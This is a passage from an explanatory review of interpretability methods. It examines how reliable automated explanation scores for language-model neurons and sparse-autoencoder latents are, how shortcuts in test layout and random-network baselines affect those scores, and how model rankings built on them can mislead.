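| Sample of texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

By the usual convention, reliability of 0.75 or more is good and less than 0.5 is poor. Simulation scores were very reliable when only the wording of a description changed, so they seem to depend on its meaning rather than its phrasing. However, the same model did the rewording and the scoring, which may have made the scores look more reliable than they are. With a new sample of texts, the reliability of simulation scores was about zero.

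These two results are not directly comparable. Van der Ben and colleagues kept the test texts fixed when they reworded a description, but when they drew a new sample, the explainer also saw new examples and wrote a new description. Either the new texts or the new description could have changed the score. One latent helps to separate the two effects. Its five descriptions were almost identical, but its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the test texts caused the noise, which is plausible for this latent, but it is only one case.

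Two other details suggest that the figure of about zero is too pessimistic for simulation in general. The first is that the average simulation score over all latents on Pythia was −0.12 in one sample and 0.52 in another. With some 240 latents, chance differences between texts should move the average by only a few hundredths, so something probably changed between samples that affected all the latents together. The ICC counts such a shift as unreliability. The second is that the published prompt calls for one number per text from the scorer, although the paper describes simulation as predicting a value for every token. If the code follows the prompt, each correlation is computed from far fewer numbers than in OpenAI's method, which makes it noisier.

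Fuzzing had low reliability under every change, even rewording. Its average score on Pythia stayed between 0.53 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5, so the scorer could hardly do the task and there was little real difference between latents for the test to detect. Because fuzzing had agreed best with human ratings in the comparison by Paulo and colleagues, the weakness may lie in this version of the test.

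### When a different corpus gives a different answer

A low ICC across corpora is harder to interpret, because a latent's score can differ between corpora even when the test is sound. A latent for legal language may have a clear meaning in court rulings and almost nothing to respond to in computer code. Van der Ben and colleagues accept that such a latent might score differently because it is specialised, and that the difference would not be an error in the test.

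*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) had described a related problem for neurons in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A neuron's apparent meaning changed with the dataset from which the researchers took its top sentences. For example, if the invented legal neuron really responded to "terms and conditions", it would look like a legal neuron in a collection of contracts and might look like an online shopping neuron in a collection of web pages. Both descriptions would fit the passages they were based on but would be wrong as general statements. A description and its score therefore always depend on the text used, and a high score on one corpus doesn't guarantee a high score on another.

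Specialisation can't explain everything that van der Ben and colleagues found. The Pile and C4 both consist largely of general text, but the ten latents with the highest simulation scores on one overlapped with the top ten on the other less than expected by chance. The corpus also affected which latents they could test. Of the latents sampled for Pythia, 258 were active somewhere in the Pile texts and only 215 in the Wikipedia texts. When they required ten activating texts for each latent, they lost about half the latents.

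### Stable averages and unstable rankings

Detection on Pythia is the clearest real example of the pattern in the invented table. Its average score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five samples, but its ICC was only 0.18, so the scores of individual latents mostly weren't repeatable.

This matters to anyone who uses scores to choose units for closer study. With 250 latents, two random top-ten lists would share 0.4 latents on average. Van der Ben and colleagues found that across different samples of texts, the top tens for simulation, detection and purity overlapped about as much as random lists, or less. Across rewordings of the same descriptions, the simulation and detection lists for Apertus shared about nine of their ten latents.

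They also compared three SAE designs, since researchers often use explanation scores to argue that one design is better than another. For simulation on Pythia, the sample of texts accounted for an estimated 50% of the variation in scores, the corpus for 38% and the SAE design for 2%. The largest share for SAE design was 15%, for detection on Apertus. (The paper's main text gives slightly different percentages from the appendix, including 11% for this last figure.) The percentages leave out differences between latents, so they show the relative sizes of these sources but not their shares of the total variation.

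Four pipeline choices together will easily outweigh one design choice, so their combined share is less informative than the share of each choice. In the Apertus detection scores, design mattered slightly more than the explainer or the wording. But no design consistently scored higher than the others. On Pythia, the largest gap between two designs was 0.44 standard deviations, on simulation, and the same two differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing.

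Researchers can't check reliability just by comparing the descriptions from different runs. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the descriptions stayed very similar even where scores varied a great deal. They studied only latents, in one layer of each model and with a single scorer. A similar study of neurons could give better or worse figures.

### Rules that never read the description

A score can also be repeatable because the layout of the test gives away the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) looked for such giveaways using simple rules that ignore both the description and the text and use only how the test item was built.

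Neuronpedia keeps the results of fuzzing tests for latents in GPT-2 Small. Each activating text is a window of 17 tokens cut around the latent's strongest activation. For 500 randomly chosen latents, that activation fell on the middle token 91% of the time. Fuzzing marks the most active tokens in these texts, so the middle token is almost always marked. In texts that don't activate the latent, the software chooses which tokens to mark with a random-number generator that it resets each time, and it almost never chooses the middle one. The rule "answer yes if the middle token is marked" therefore gets nearly every answer right.

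The number of marks is a second giveaway. The non-activating texts had 3.6 marks on average and the activating ones 1.9. Chen found similar patterns in other data:

| Test items | Rule | Balanced accuracy of the rule | Language-model scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, 500 GPT-2 latents | Yes if the middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, 500 GPT-2 latents | Count the marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
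| Neuronpedia, 12 Gemma latents | Count the marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Built with EleutherAI's current code, 50 GPT-2 latents | Yes unless the 25th token has a mark | 0.978 | None stored |

Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the version of the code that probably produced them. If the positions in the non-activating texts were instead completely random, the middle-token rule would average 0.880, still above 0.838, but it would beat the language models in only 523 of 1,001 test runs, which could be chance. The result from counting marks is safer because it doesn't depend on this guess. The Gemma figures come from only 27 runs.

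EleutherAI's code also used the same random seed to pick examples for the explainer and for the test, so the explainer had already seen ten of the 50 test texts for every latent.

All these rules exploit a difference between the two groups of items. Chen shows that the best possible rule of this kind has a balanced accuracy of

½ × (1 + *d*)

where *d* measures how different the marks are in activating and non-activating texts, from 0 if they follow the same pattern to 1 if they never look alike. If a test designer gave each non-activating text the marks of some randomly chosen activating text, *d* would be 0 and no such rule could do better than guessing. Chen derived this remedy but didn't build a test with it.

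### Which text, or which word?

On OpenAI's neuron explanation test, a simulator can get a respectable correlation just by recognising which texts are active, without knowing which words activate the neuron. OpenAI's published files list each neuron's five top-activating texts before the random ones. For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, Chen tried a rule that predicts 1 for every token in the first five texts and 0 for every other token. The rule scored 0.227 on average, against 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions, and did better than GPT-4 on 287 of the neurons. Chen thought of the rule after seeing the data, which makes the result somewhat optimistic. GPT-4 wasn't shown the order of the texts in the files, so the result isn't evidence that it exploited that order.

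To see how, take the two invented sentences from the discussion of simulation: "The court said that the tenant owes rent", in which the neuron had activations of 8 for "court", 6 for "tenant" and 2 for "owes", and "My sister put the cat in a box", in which it was silent. The correlation over both sentences splits into two parts,

score = *W* / *D* + *B* / *D*

where *D* is the usual denominator of the correlation. To get *W*, subtract from every true and predicted activation the average of its own sentence, multiply the two results for each word, and add up the products. To get *B*, replace every activation by its sentence's average and do the same with the overall average. *W* therefore reflects whether the simulator picked the right words within a sentence, and *B* whether it picked the right sentence.

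With the description "legal terms", *W* is 52, *B* is 16 and *D* is 79.6. The score of 0.85 is the sum of 0.65 from picking words and 0.20 from picking the sentence. The table compares this with two other ways of making predictions:

| Prediction | From picking words | From picking the sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Legal terms" | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| "Nouns" | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 |
| The same value for every word in the court sentence, 0 elsewhere | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

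The last rule contains no information about words, but scores almost as well as "nouns". In this example, a rule that gives every word in a sentence the same value can score at most 0.43, which is the square root of the share of the neuron's variance that lies between sentences (16/88). For OpenAI's neurons, this limit was 0.288 on average, well above GPT-4's score.

The split can also change how one judges a new scorer. Chen tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, on the same 400 neurons and descriptions. Jev scored 0.197, which was 0.037 more than GPT-4. Picking the right texts accounted for 0.027 of this lead, and picking the right tokens for only 0.010. When Chen compared the rank order of activations instead of their values, Jev had no lead.

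### Do the giveaways change any conclusions?

A test can contain a giveaway that its scorers don't use. A scorer that followed the middle-token rule would get a few of Neuronpedia's fuzzing items wrong. Chen found 16 such items for each of three language-model scorers. Each scorer correctly accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating texts with no mark in the middle, and correctly rejected the other five items. The sample is very small, but these results don't suggest that the scorers relied on the middle token. Scorers did tend to be more accurate on latents where counting marks worked well, so Chen leaves open whether they used the count.

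Chen also built new test texts for 49 of the GPT-2 latents by cutting 64-token windows from ordinary web text, so that the peak could fall anywhere. A rule based on the middle token scored 0.003 on them. Jev's simulation scores averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's texts and 0.331 on the new ones, and were lower on the new ones for 44 of the 49 latents. The new texts were also longer and included more random passages, so the change in layout may not account for the whole drop.

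The ranking of the latents changed much less. The rank correlation between Jev's scores on the two sets was 0.73, while the correlation between its scores on Neuronpedia's texts and the middle-token rule's scores was 0.51. A test Chen had planned in advance didn't show that the giveaway had reordered the latents, but it could have missed a moderate distortion. When Chen ran the same test on artificial rankings, it didn't detect a distortion until the layout had about 60% of the weight in the scores.

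The scorers did use the descriptions they were given. On the clean texts, Jev scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them among the latents. Picking the right tokens accounted for 0.285 of the 0.331. An openly available Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. A simulation score can therefore carry information about a description if the test is built well.

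The scores were also fairly repeatable. Chen estimated from split halves of the data that noise alone would limit the agreement between two rankings of the latents to about 0.9, far above the near-zero reliability that van der Ben and colleagues found for simulation. The two results are compatible if much of the noise in the earlier study came from new descriptions or from using one number per text, because in Chen's check each latent kept the same description and Jev predicted a value for every token. But even Jev couldn't reliably choose between different descriptions of the same latent. The best-scoring description differed between two halves of one set of texts for more than a quarter of the latents, about as often as it differed between the two sets.

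Scorers trained for the task have more opportunity to learn the layout. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's texts to predict from a latent's description which tokens activate it, and it scored 0.526 on latents it hadn't seen. The same model trained without descriptions scored 0.438. On the clean texts, the version with descriptions scored only 0.193. This is a reason to be careful with high scores from any trained simulator, including the one Transluce used, unless its developers also report its score without descriptions.

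### Tests that fail to notice a wrong description

A score that no shortcut can reach may still be too generous to bad descriptions. Correlation passed both of the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, with missing labels and with extra ones, but only when they computed it over all inputs or an even sample of them. OpenAI used top-and-random samples, and with those it failed:

| Measure | Score falls when labels are missing | Score falls when there are extra labels |
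|---|---|---|
| Correlation, even sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Rank correlation, even sample | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% |

Their top-and-random samples had 25 strongly activating inputs and 25 random ones. A sample with so few random inputs, like OpenAI's with five random excerpts, will rarely include one that the description wrongly covers. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues found so many false alarms in descriptions that OpenAI had scored at 0.8 or more.

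Balanced accuracy, the score usually reported for detection and fuzzing tests, also often failed to detect the extra labels. As with AUROC, the main cause is that most concepts are rare. When Oikarinen and colleagues simulated neurons active on more than 10% of inputs, all the measures except precision among strong activations detected the extra labels, but latents are usually active far less often. The results were nearly the same when they replaced the random extra labels with a real broader category, such as "animal" for "dog", so the failures aren't an artefact of random labels.

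### The bias in human ratings

The problem remains with human judges if they see only the inputs that activate a neuron most. In many studies of image networks, researchers paid people online to rate how well a description fitted the images that most activated a neuron. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that these ratings measure only precision among strong activations, so a description that is far too broad can get a perfect rating.

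Having people label every image in a dataset would cost about $600 for each description. Labelling a small random sample is cheaper, but the sample would often contain no image of the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues instead showed people more of the images that were likely to matter, those with high activations that an image-recognition model also matched to the description. They then corrected for the uneven selection, so an image with 50 times the normal chance of selection counts for one-fiftieth as much. The corrected result estimates the correlation over the whole dataset, and the method needed about 30 times fewer labels than random sampling. Top-and-random scores also use extra examples of strong activity, but without the correction.

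Raters' mistakes were another source of error. In a trial with clear concepts such as "lizard", 13% of answers were wrong. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, raters with that error rate would wrongly report it in about 130 images for every one that contains it. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combined the answers with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was to be present. If that estimate is 1% and two raters both answer yes, the probability that the concept is present is only 31%. Altogether, the researchers' changes cut the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720.

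Oikarinen and colleagues then compared five ways of describing neurons, using 100 neurons from each of two image networks. The best method, which chooses descriptions to fit the whole range of a neuron's activations, had an average correlation of 0.19. Two methods based on large language models averaged 0.12, even though they can produce much more detailed descriptions. The researchers think this is partly because these methods use only the strongest activations, which makes their descriptions too specific. Two of the researchers had developed the best method, and it relies on the same image-recognition model that helped to choose the images and interpret the answers. It still came first when they interpreted the answers without that model, but the second and third methods swapped places in one network, where the gap between them was small enough to be chance.

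### What should come with a score?

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that every paper report, at minimum, the corpus, how many activating texts the researchers used and how they picked them, how many times they repeated the sampling, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. They suggest treating scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5, or if the top-ranked units in two runs overlap less than twice as much as chance would predict. They held the scorer fixed and didn't study its effect, so papers should also report the scorer's name and version.

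Their list concerns repeatability, but a test could easily be repeatable even if its layout gives away the answer. Chen would therefore report each score alongside the best result of any rule that ignores the description and the result with shuffled descriptions. For simulation, researchers should also report separately the part of the score that comes from picking tokens within a text. They also need to record how they compute activations. Language models often expect a special marker at the start of a text, and when Chen left it out, the recomputed activations for Neuronpedia's texts had a median correlation of only 0.08 with the stored ones, compared with 0.98 when the marker was included.

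The sanity checks also require the measure to be correlation, F1 or something similar, calculated over either an even sample or a sample with extra active texts and a correction for them.

Repeating the test and averaging the results can make individual scores more reliable. By a standard formula, averaging *m* runs with a reliability of *r* gives a reliability of

*m* × *r* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

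For detection with new samples of texts, *r* was 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus. Reaching 0.75 would take about 14 runs on Pythia and 40 on Apertus. Where *r* is zero, as it was for simulation in the same study, no number of runs would help, and the researchers would have to change the test. Finding out which case applies takes comparatively little work. The five samples for Pythia took about 6,000 calls to language models and six hours, and a few hundred randomly chosen units are enough to estimate *r*, even if a project later scores hundreds of thousands.

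## Can the scores rank one model against another?

Whole models might be easier to compare than single neurons, because an average over hundreds of units can be repeatable even when the individual scores are not, as happened with the detection scores on Pythia. Both models must go through the same test, so the most useful comparisons come from studies in which one team scored every model.

### Larger and more accurate models often score lower

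In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI described neurons in GPT-2 XL and compared explanation scores across language models of different sizes. Their method worked poorly for larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. Atkinson and Feucht put this more strongly in their class notes, writing that explanation scores "plummet" as the model being explained grows.

Ranking models by these scores would have favoured small ones, but it's unclear how much of the larger models' lower scores comes from the neurons themselves. A neuron gets a low score if its pattern is too subtle for the explainer. A better explainer might raise the scores of large models more than those of small ones and so change the ranking.

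Scores also improved with different activation functions, so a developer could raise a model's rank by changing only the activation function, without improving the model's behavior.

There is much more data for image networks. Zimmermann and colleagues had two reasons to expect that larger networks would be easier to understand. A larger network has more units, so each unit might not have to represent several features. Networks trained on more images also tend to make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features that people use. The nine networks in the group's 2023 study had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from one million to 400 million images. The researchers tested about 84 randomly chosen units in each network and released more than 130,000 human responses (one version of the abstract gives 120,000).

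None of the networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was the smallest and almost a decade old at the time. With photographs as reference images, people did about equally well on every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. The two newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were harder to interpret than GoogLeNet. The networks' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85%, but their interpretability varied much less.

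A network's rank can depend on how researchers show people what a unit responds to. When people saw synthetic images, a ResNet-50 network trained to resist adversarial attacks was clearly easier to interpret than the ordinary version, and it ranked above every other network except GoogLeNet. The networks scored nearly the same when people saw photographs instead.

Zimmermann and colleagues extended the ranking to 835 image networks using the Machine Interpretability Score, which replaces the human participants with a program. GoogLeNet came first again. Average scores ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91. More accurate networks tended to score lower, but the correlation was moderate, at about −0.5, so accuracy doesn't fully determine the score.

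Most of the differences between networks came from their worst units. The best units scored about equally well in all the networks, but some networks also had a group of units that scored just above chance (0.5). As a hypothetical example, if readable units scored 0.92 and unreadable ones 0.55, a network with 10% unreadable units would average 0.88, and one with 30% would average 0.81. These two averages span most of the range in the real ranking, even though the readable units are equally readable in both networks.

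Zimmermann and colleagues also followed one ResNet-50 through 100 passes over its training images. Its average score was already above chance before training and rose to about 0.93 during the first pass. The score then fell for the rest of training, while the network became more accurate. After one pass, its average score was higher than that of any of the 835 finished networks.

They suggest that a network first learns simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder for people to recognise. This is a hypothesis, but the units whose scores fell most seem to fit it. If it's right, the score partly measures how simple a network's features are, and networks that have learned less would rank higher.

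### A network built to have readable neurons

Most of these networks differ in size, accuracy and design, so it's hard to tell which difference affects the scores. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained 35 small five-layer language models on the same simple children's stories, with the same random seed and order of examples. The models differed only in the number of neurons in each MLP layer and how many of those could be active at once.

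In the sparse models, each MLP layer keeps its *K* largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The main model has 8,192 neurons per layer and keeps eight, so the average neuron is active on about 0.1% of tokens. Because so few neurons can be active together, each has to specialise.

For 100 randomly chosen neurons in each model tested, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from the texts with the highest activations. It then used the description to sort 20 new examples, ten active and ten silent. Guessing would give 0.5:

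| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | Gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.065 |
| Dense, about as good at predicting text as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.105 |
| Dense, as wide as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| Sparse, eight neurons active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.366 |

The second row is the fairest comparison, because both models predict text about equally well. Korznikov and colleagues describe the sparse model's score as 43% higher (0.866 against 0.605). But guessing would score 0.5, so the sparse model is about 3.5 times as far above chance as the other model. It is 2.2 times as far above chance as the dense model of the same width, so most of the improvement comes from sparsity and some from width.

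The confidence intervals are far apart (0.82 to 0.91 for the sparse model and 0.55 to 0.65 for the matched dense model), so the sample of neurons is unlikely to explain the gap. This is good evidence that explanation scores can detect a real difference between two models, at least when the difference is large and deliberate. The result also shows that a language model can have readable neurons without predicting text any worse, although the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense one.

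The neurons also affected the output. After the words "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. When Korznikov and colleagues set all but 11 neurons to zero, the probability was 95% of its normal value. When they set only those 11 to zero, it fell to about 20%. For 14 of 15 other prompts, they found groups of at most 50 neurons that met the same 95% standard. The typical group had 12 neurons.

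They then trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one. Each neuron in the dense version mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. A network can therefore perform similar computations with neurons that each do one thing or many, and a per-neuron score will depend on which kind it has. Bau and colleagues had seen the same when they mixed the units of a layer in an image network.

### Random networks can score well too

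The table above compares each score with guessing. Another useful comparison is with a network that has learned nothing. If such a network scores almost as well as a trained one, a high score can't show that the trained network has learned anything worth describing.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this comparison on latents. They took Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and made several versions of each:

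| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | They replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | They did the same but kept the trained vectors that represent tokens |
| Step 0 | They used the weights Pythia had before training began |
| Control | They kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred |

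They re-randomised the models as well as using step 0 because training changes the typical size of a model's weights. The re-randomised versions keep the trained sizes and lose only what the weights had learned. The control instead keeps everything the weights had learned but removes any consistent link between a word and its vector, so descriptions should be useless.

For each version, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on several layers and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write and test descriptions of the latents. They mainly used fuzzing for the tests and summarised the results as AUROC.

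In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The randomised models cannot predict text, yet by these scores alone their latents look about as interpretable as those of a working language model. The detection test gave similar results, as did SAEs trained on ten times as much text.

In a random network, the word "papers" has the same input vector each time it appears. The random weights turn that vector into something meaningless but much the same each time, so an SAE can assign a latent to it. The explainer receives texts in which the latent is active on "papers" and describes it accordingly, and the scorer then finds the marked word easily. Heap and colleagues found such a latent in a step-0 model, and others for "trainers", "small" and "tasks".

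Some of the descriptions were poor even for these simple latents. One latent in a re-randomised model was active on the token "Stark" in texts about Tony Stark, a symphony orchestra in Starkville and a lighting designer at Stark Raving Solutions. The explainer described it as responding to nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something.

The mathematics of superposition offers a more general reason. Suppose that the vector entering a layer is a sum of a few concepts out of many, *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a long list of mostly zeros and each column of *D* is the direction for one concept. Multiplying by any weight matrix *W* gives

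*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The list *z* hasn't changed, and only the directions differ. An SAE looks for a short list of active directions, so it can find one here whether or not *W* has learned anything. In experiments with small networks and word vectors, Heap and colleagues found signs that a random network might even make its input look sparser. They leave open whether the structure in their large models came mostly from the text or from the networks.

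### Why the gap narrowed with size

At the smallest sizes, the scores did distinguish trained models from randomised ones. The randomised versions of Pythia-70M scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and randomised models narrowed as the models grew. This fits a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that explanation scores distinguished well between a trained one-layer transformer and a random one. That result need not hold for models with billions of parameters, so the two studies don't conflict.

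Heap and colleagues don't establish why the gap narrows. Scores rose with model size for every version except the control, and they suspect the size of the SAEs is the reason. Each SAE had 64 latents for every dimension of the model's vectors, or about 33,000 for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest. With more latents, each can cover something narrower, such as a single word, and narrow patterns are easier to describe. A random model also has many single-word patterns, so its scores would rise too. As both scores approach the maximum, there is also less room for a gap.

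OpenAI's scores for neurons fell as models grew, while these scores for SAE latents rose. But the larger models may have scored better only because the researchers gave them larger SAEs.

One remedy is to subtract the score of a random version of the same model. A similar problem arose in research on lenses, which translate a direction inside a model into a list of tokens. A score can measure how well those tokens belong together. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that a new lens gave higher scores than an older one, but also did so for randomly generated matrices. If the new lens raised scores from 0.30 to 0.50 on a real model and from 0.20 to 0.35 on random matrices (invented numbers), only 0.05 of the improvement would be specific to the real model.

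For the Pythia models, subtracting the score of each model's random version would probably reverse the ranking. The largest models have the highest scores but the smallest gap between trained and random versions, so they would move from the top to the bottom. Neither ranking is obviously right. Ranking by the original scores favours models with narrow latents, while subtracting lowers a large model's rank because its random version also produces latents that are easy to describe.

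### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues expected the trained and random models to have different kinds of latents, even where their scores were alike. To check, they measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. For a latent's most strongly activating texts, let *p*ₜ be the share of its total activation that falls on token *t*. The entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log *p*ₜ

where the sum runs over all the tokens on which the latent is active. A latent that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0. One whose activation is spread evenly over "economy", "growth", "trade" and "business" has an entropy of 2, if the logarithm is to base 2.

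This measure separated the models:

| Version | Explanation score | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High, especially in large models | Rises in later layers |
| Randomised | Often similar to the trained model's | Usually lower, with no such rise |
| Control | Near chance | High in every layer |

The rise fits the idea that later layers of a trained model represent more abstract things. But entropy alone would be a bad way to rank models, because the control, whose latents respond to noise, has high entropy everywhere. It helps only when combined with the explanation score. In the randomised models, latents that were active on a wider variety of tokens tended to have worse descriptions. The trained model also had latents with both high entropy and high scores, which were active on many different words but still fitted a single description.

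It might therefore be better to compare models by the number of latents that are high on both measures than by either average. Heap and colleagues treat entropy as a proof of concept and say it doesn't measure abstractness directly. It can overstate or understate abstractness. A latent that responds to "small", "Small" and "SMALL" gets a higher entropy than one that responds to a single spelling, though it isn't much more abstract. EleutherAI's latent for "stop" after "don't" or "won't" would have an entropy of 0, even though it depends on context as well as the word.

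### Partly random autoencoders

Researchers can also keep the language model as it is and randomise the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with three restricted versions. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each latent stands for. The researchers set one of these to random values and then either froze it or let it change only a little during training:

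| Version | What stays random | Share of variation reconstructed | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Directions can move only slightly from a random start | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | Directions | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | The pattern each latent looks for | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The reconstruction figures are for one SAE design, and the editing figures are for another. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in, without changing other facts about Paris.

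Korznikov and colleagues computed explanation scores for 200 latents sampled from each SAE. GPT-4o-mini described each latent and then sorted 50 activating texts from 50 others. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90, and the one with a soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 (the abstract gives 0.87). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high score doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found meaningful features, which they present as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment on SAEs.

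The result is less dramatic than "random SAEs score as well as trained ones", because the soft-frozen SAE learns a great deal. Its encoder is free to learn when each latent should be active, and explanation scores depend only on that. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, but this leaves more freedom than it may seem. If *r* is a latent's random starting direction and *t* is a useful direction at right angles to it, the SAE can learn

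*d* = 0.8 × *r* + 0.6 × *t*

This direction is still within the limit, and its cosine similarity with *t* is 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The decoder can therefore move a long way towards a useful direction.

The frozen encoder is a stricter test because what activates each latent is essentially random. About 30% of these latents still scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. Some of the 73,728 latents will match a recognisable topic by chance. But this result is much weaker than 0.88, which suggests that explanation scores do depend on whether the encoder has learned anything. The scores come from a single run of the test.

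*Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* reports a similar result from an earlier experiment on a language model's MLP layer, where latents scored higher than both neurons and random directions. One latent scored 0.38 with a description about the dollar sign, but it was also active on the pound and euro signs, so a broader description might have scored higher. The scores can thus distinguish learned latents from random directions, but they are less able to distinguish a fully trained SAE from a partly trained one.

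Korznikov and colleagues also trained four SAE designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. In the more realistic setting, where some features were much more common than others, all four reconstructed about 71% of the variation. However, three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. Designs that score the same on a standard measure can therefore differ a lot in what they find, and nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check against.

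### What an average leaves out

Almost every comparison so far uses only the average score of a model's units. Zhang and Wang found that the latents dominating an SAE's activity are harder to interpret than the rest, so how researchers average the scores can change which of two SAEs ranks higher.

In the SAEs they studied, the 30 most frequently active latents accounted for a median of 13% of the activation, and in some SAEs the top ten alone accounted for more than 30%. An invented example shows what this can do to a ranking. SAE A has 1,000 latents, ten of which produce 30% of the activation and score only 0.55. The other 990 score 0.90. In SAE B, all 1,000 latents score 0.87:

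| | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Average weighted by share of activation | 0.80 | 0.87 |

A scores higher on the plain average and B on the weighted one. In A, almost a third of the activity comes from ten latents whose descriptions are barely better than guesses, but these latents change the plain average by less than 0.004.

Small samples make the problem worse. Korznikov and colleagues drew 200 latents at random from 73,728. If ten latents dominated one of their SAEs, the sample had about a 3% chance of including any of them. More random samples would make the average more precise but would rarely show what the dominant latents do, so a researcher would have to pick those out and score them separately.

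Zhang and Wang also found that sparser SAEs, in which fewer latents are active at once, tended to have more dominant latents. This held for 17 of the 18 combinations of size and design they tested on GPT-2 Small. Researchers usually want sparse SAEs because a short list of active latents is easier to read. But training may shorten that list partly by suppressing minor latents and concentrating activity in a few that are hard to describe. Zhang and Wang leave open how much of the effect this explains. Plain averages are least reliable when the SAEs being compared differ in sparsity.

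Weighting by activation has its own weakness, because a latent can be very active without having much effect on what the model writes. The size of an activation can also be arbitrary. Suppose a neuron's activation function sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Doubling the neuron's incoming weights and its constant while halving its outgoing weights would double its activations and raise its share of the total, but the model's output would stay exactly the same. SAE developers often avoid this by giving every direction the same length, but ordinary neurons have no such rule. A weighted average for neurons would therefore need to weight by effect instead of activation.

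The choice of average also matters for image networks. In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues picked a layer at random, then a unit within it, so that layers with many units wouldn't dominate the sample. For the ranking of 835 networks, they averaged over all the units they analysed, which gives wide layers more weight. Either choice is defensible, but wider layers tended to score higher, so a network with a few very wide layers would score higher under the second method.

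### SoLU and the features a score can miss

Even a well-chosen average covers only the scored units. A network's neurons could become easier to interpret because whatever is hard to interpret has moved elsewhere in the network. This possibility came up in 2022, when Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic designed an activation function, the softmax linear unit (SoLU), to make neurons more interpretable.

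An ordinary activation function treats each neuron separately. SoLU makes the neurons in a layer compete. If *x*ᵢ is the value for neuron *i* before the activation function, its activation is

*a*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ × exp(*x*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*x*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the neurons in the layer. The fraction is close to 1 for a neuron whose value is far above all the others, so that neuron keeps its activation. When several neurons have similar values, they share the total and all become weaker. The function thus favours representing a feature with one neuron over spreading it across several.

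The change seemed to work. When people looked at the texts that most activated each neuron, they found a clear theme for a larger share of neurons in the SoLU models than in ordinary models, and the SoLU models predicted text about as well. A ranking by the share of readable neurons would have put the SoLU models ahead.

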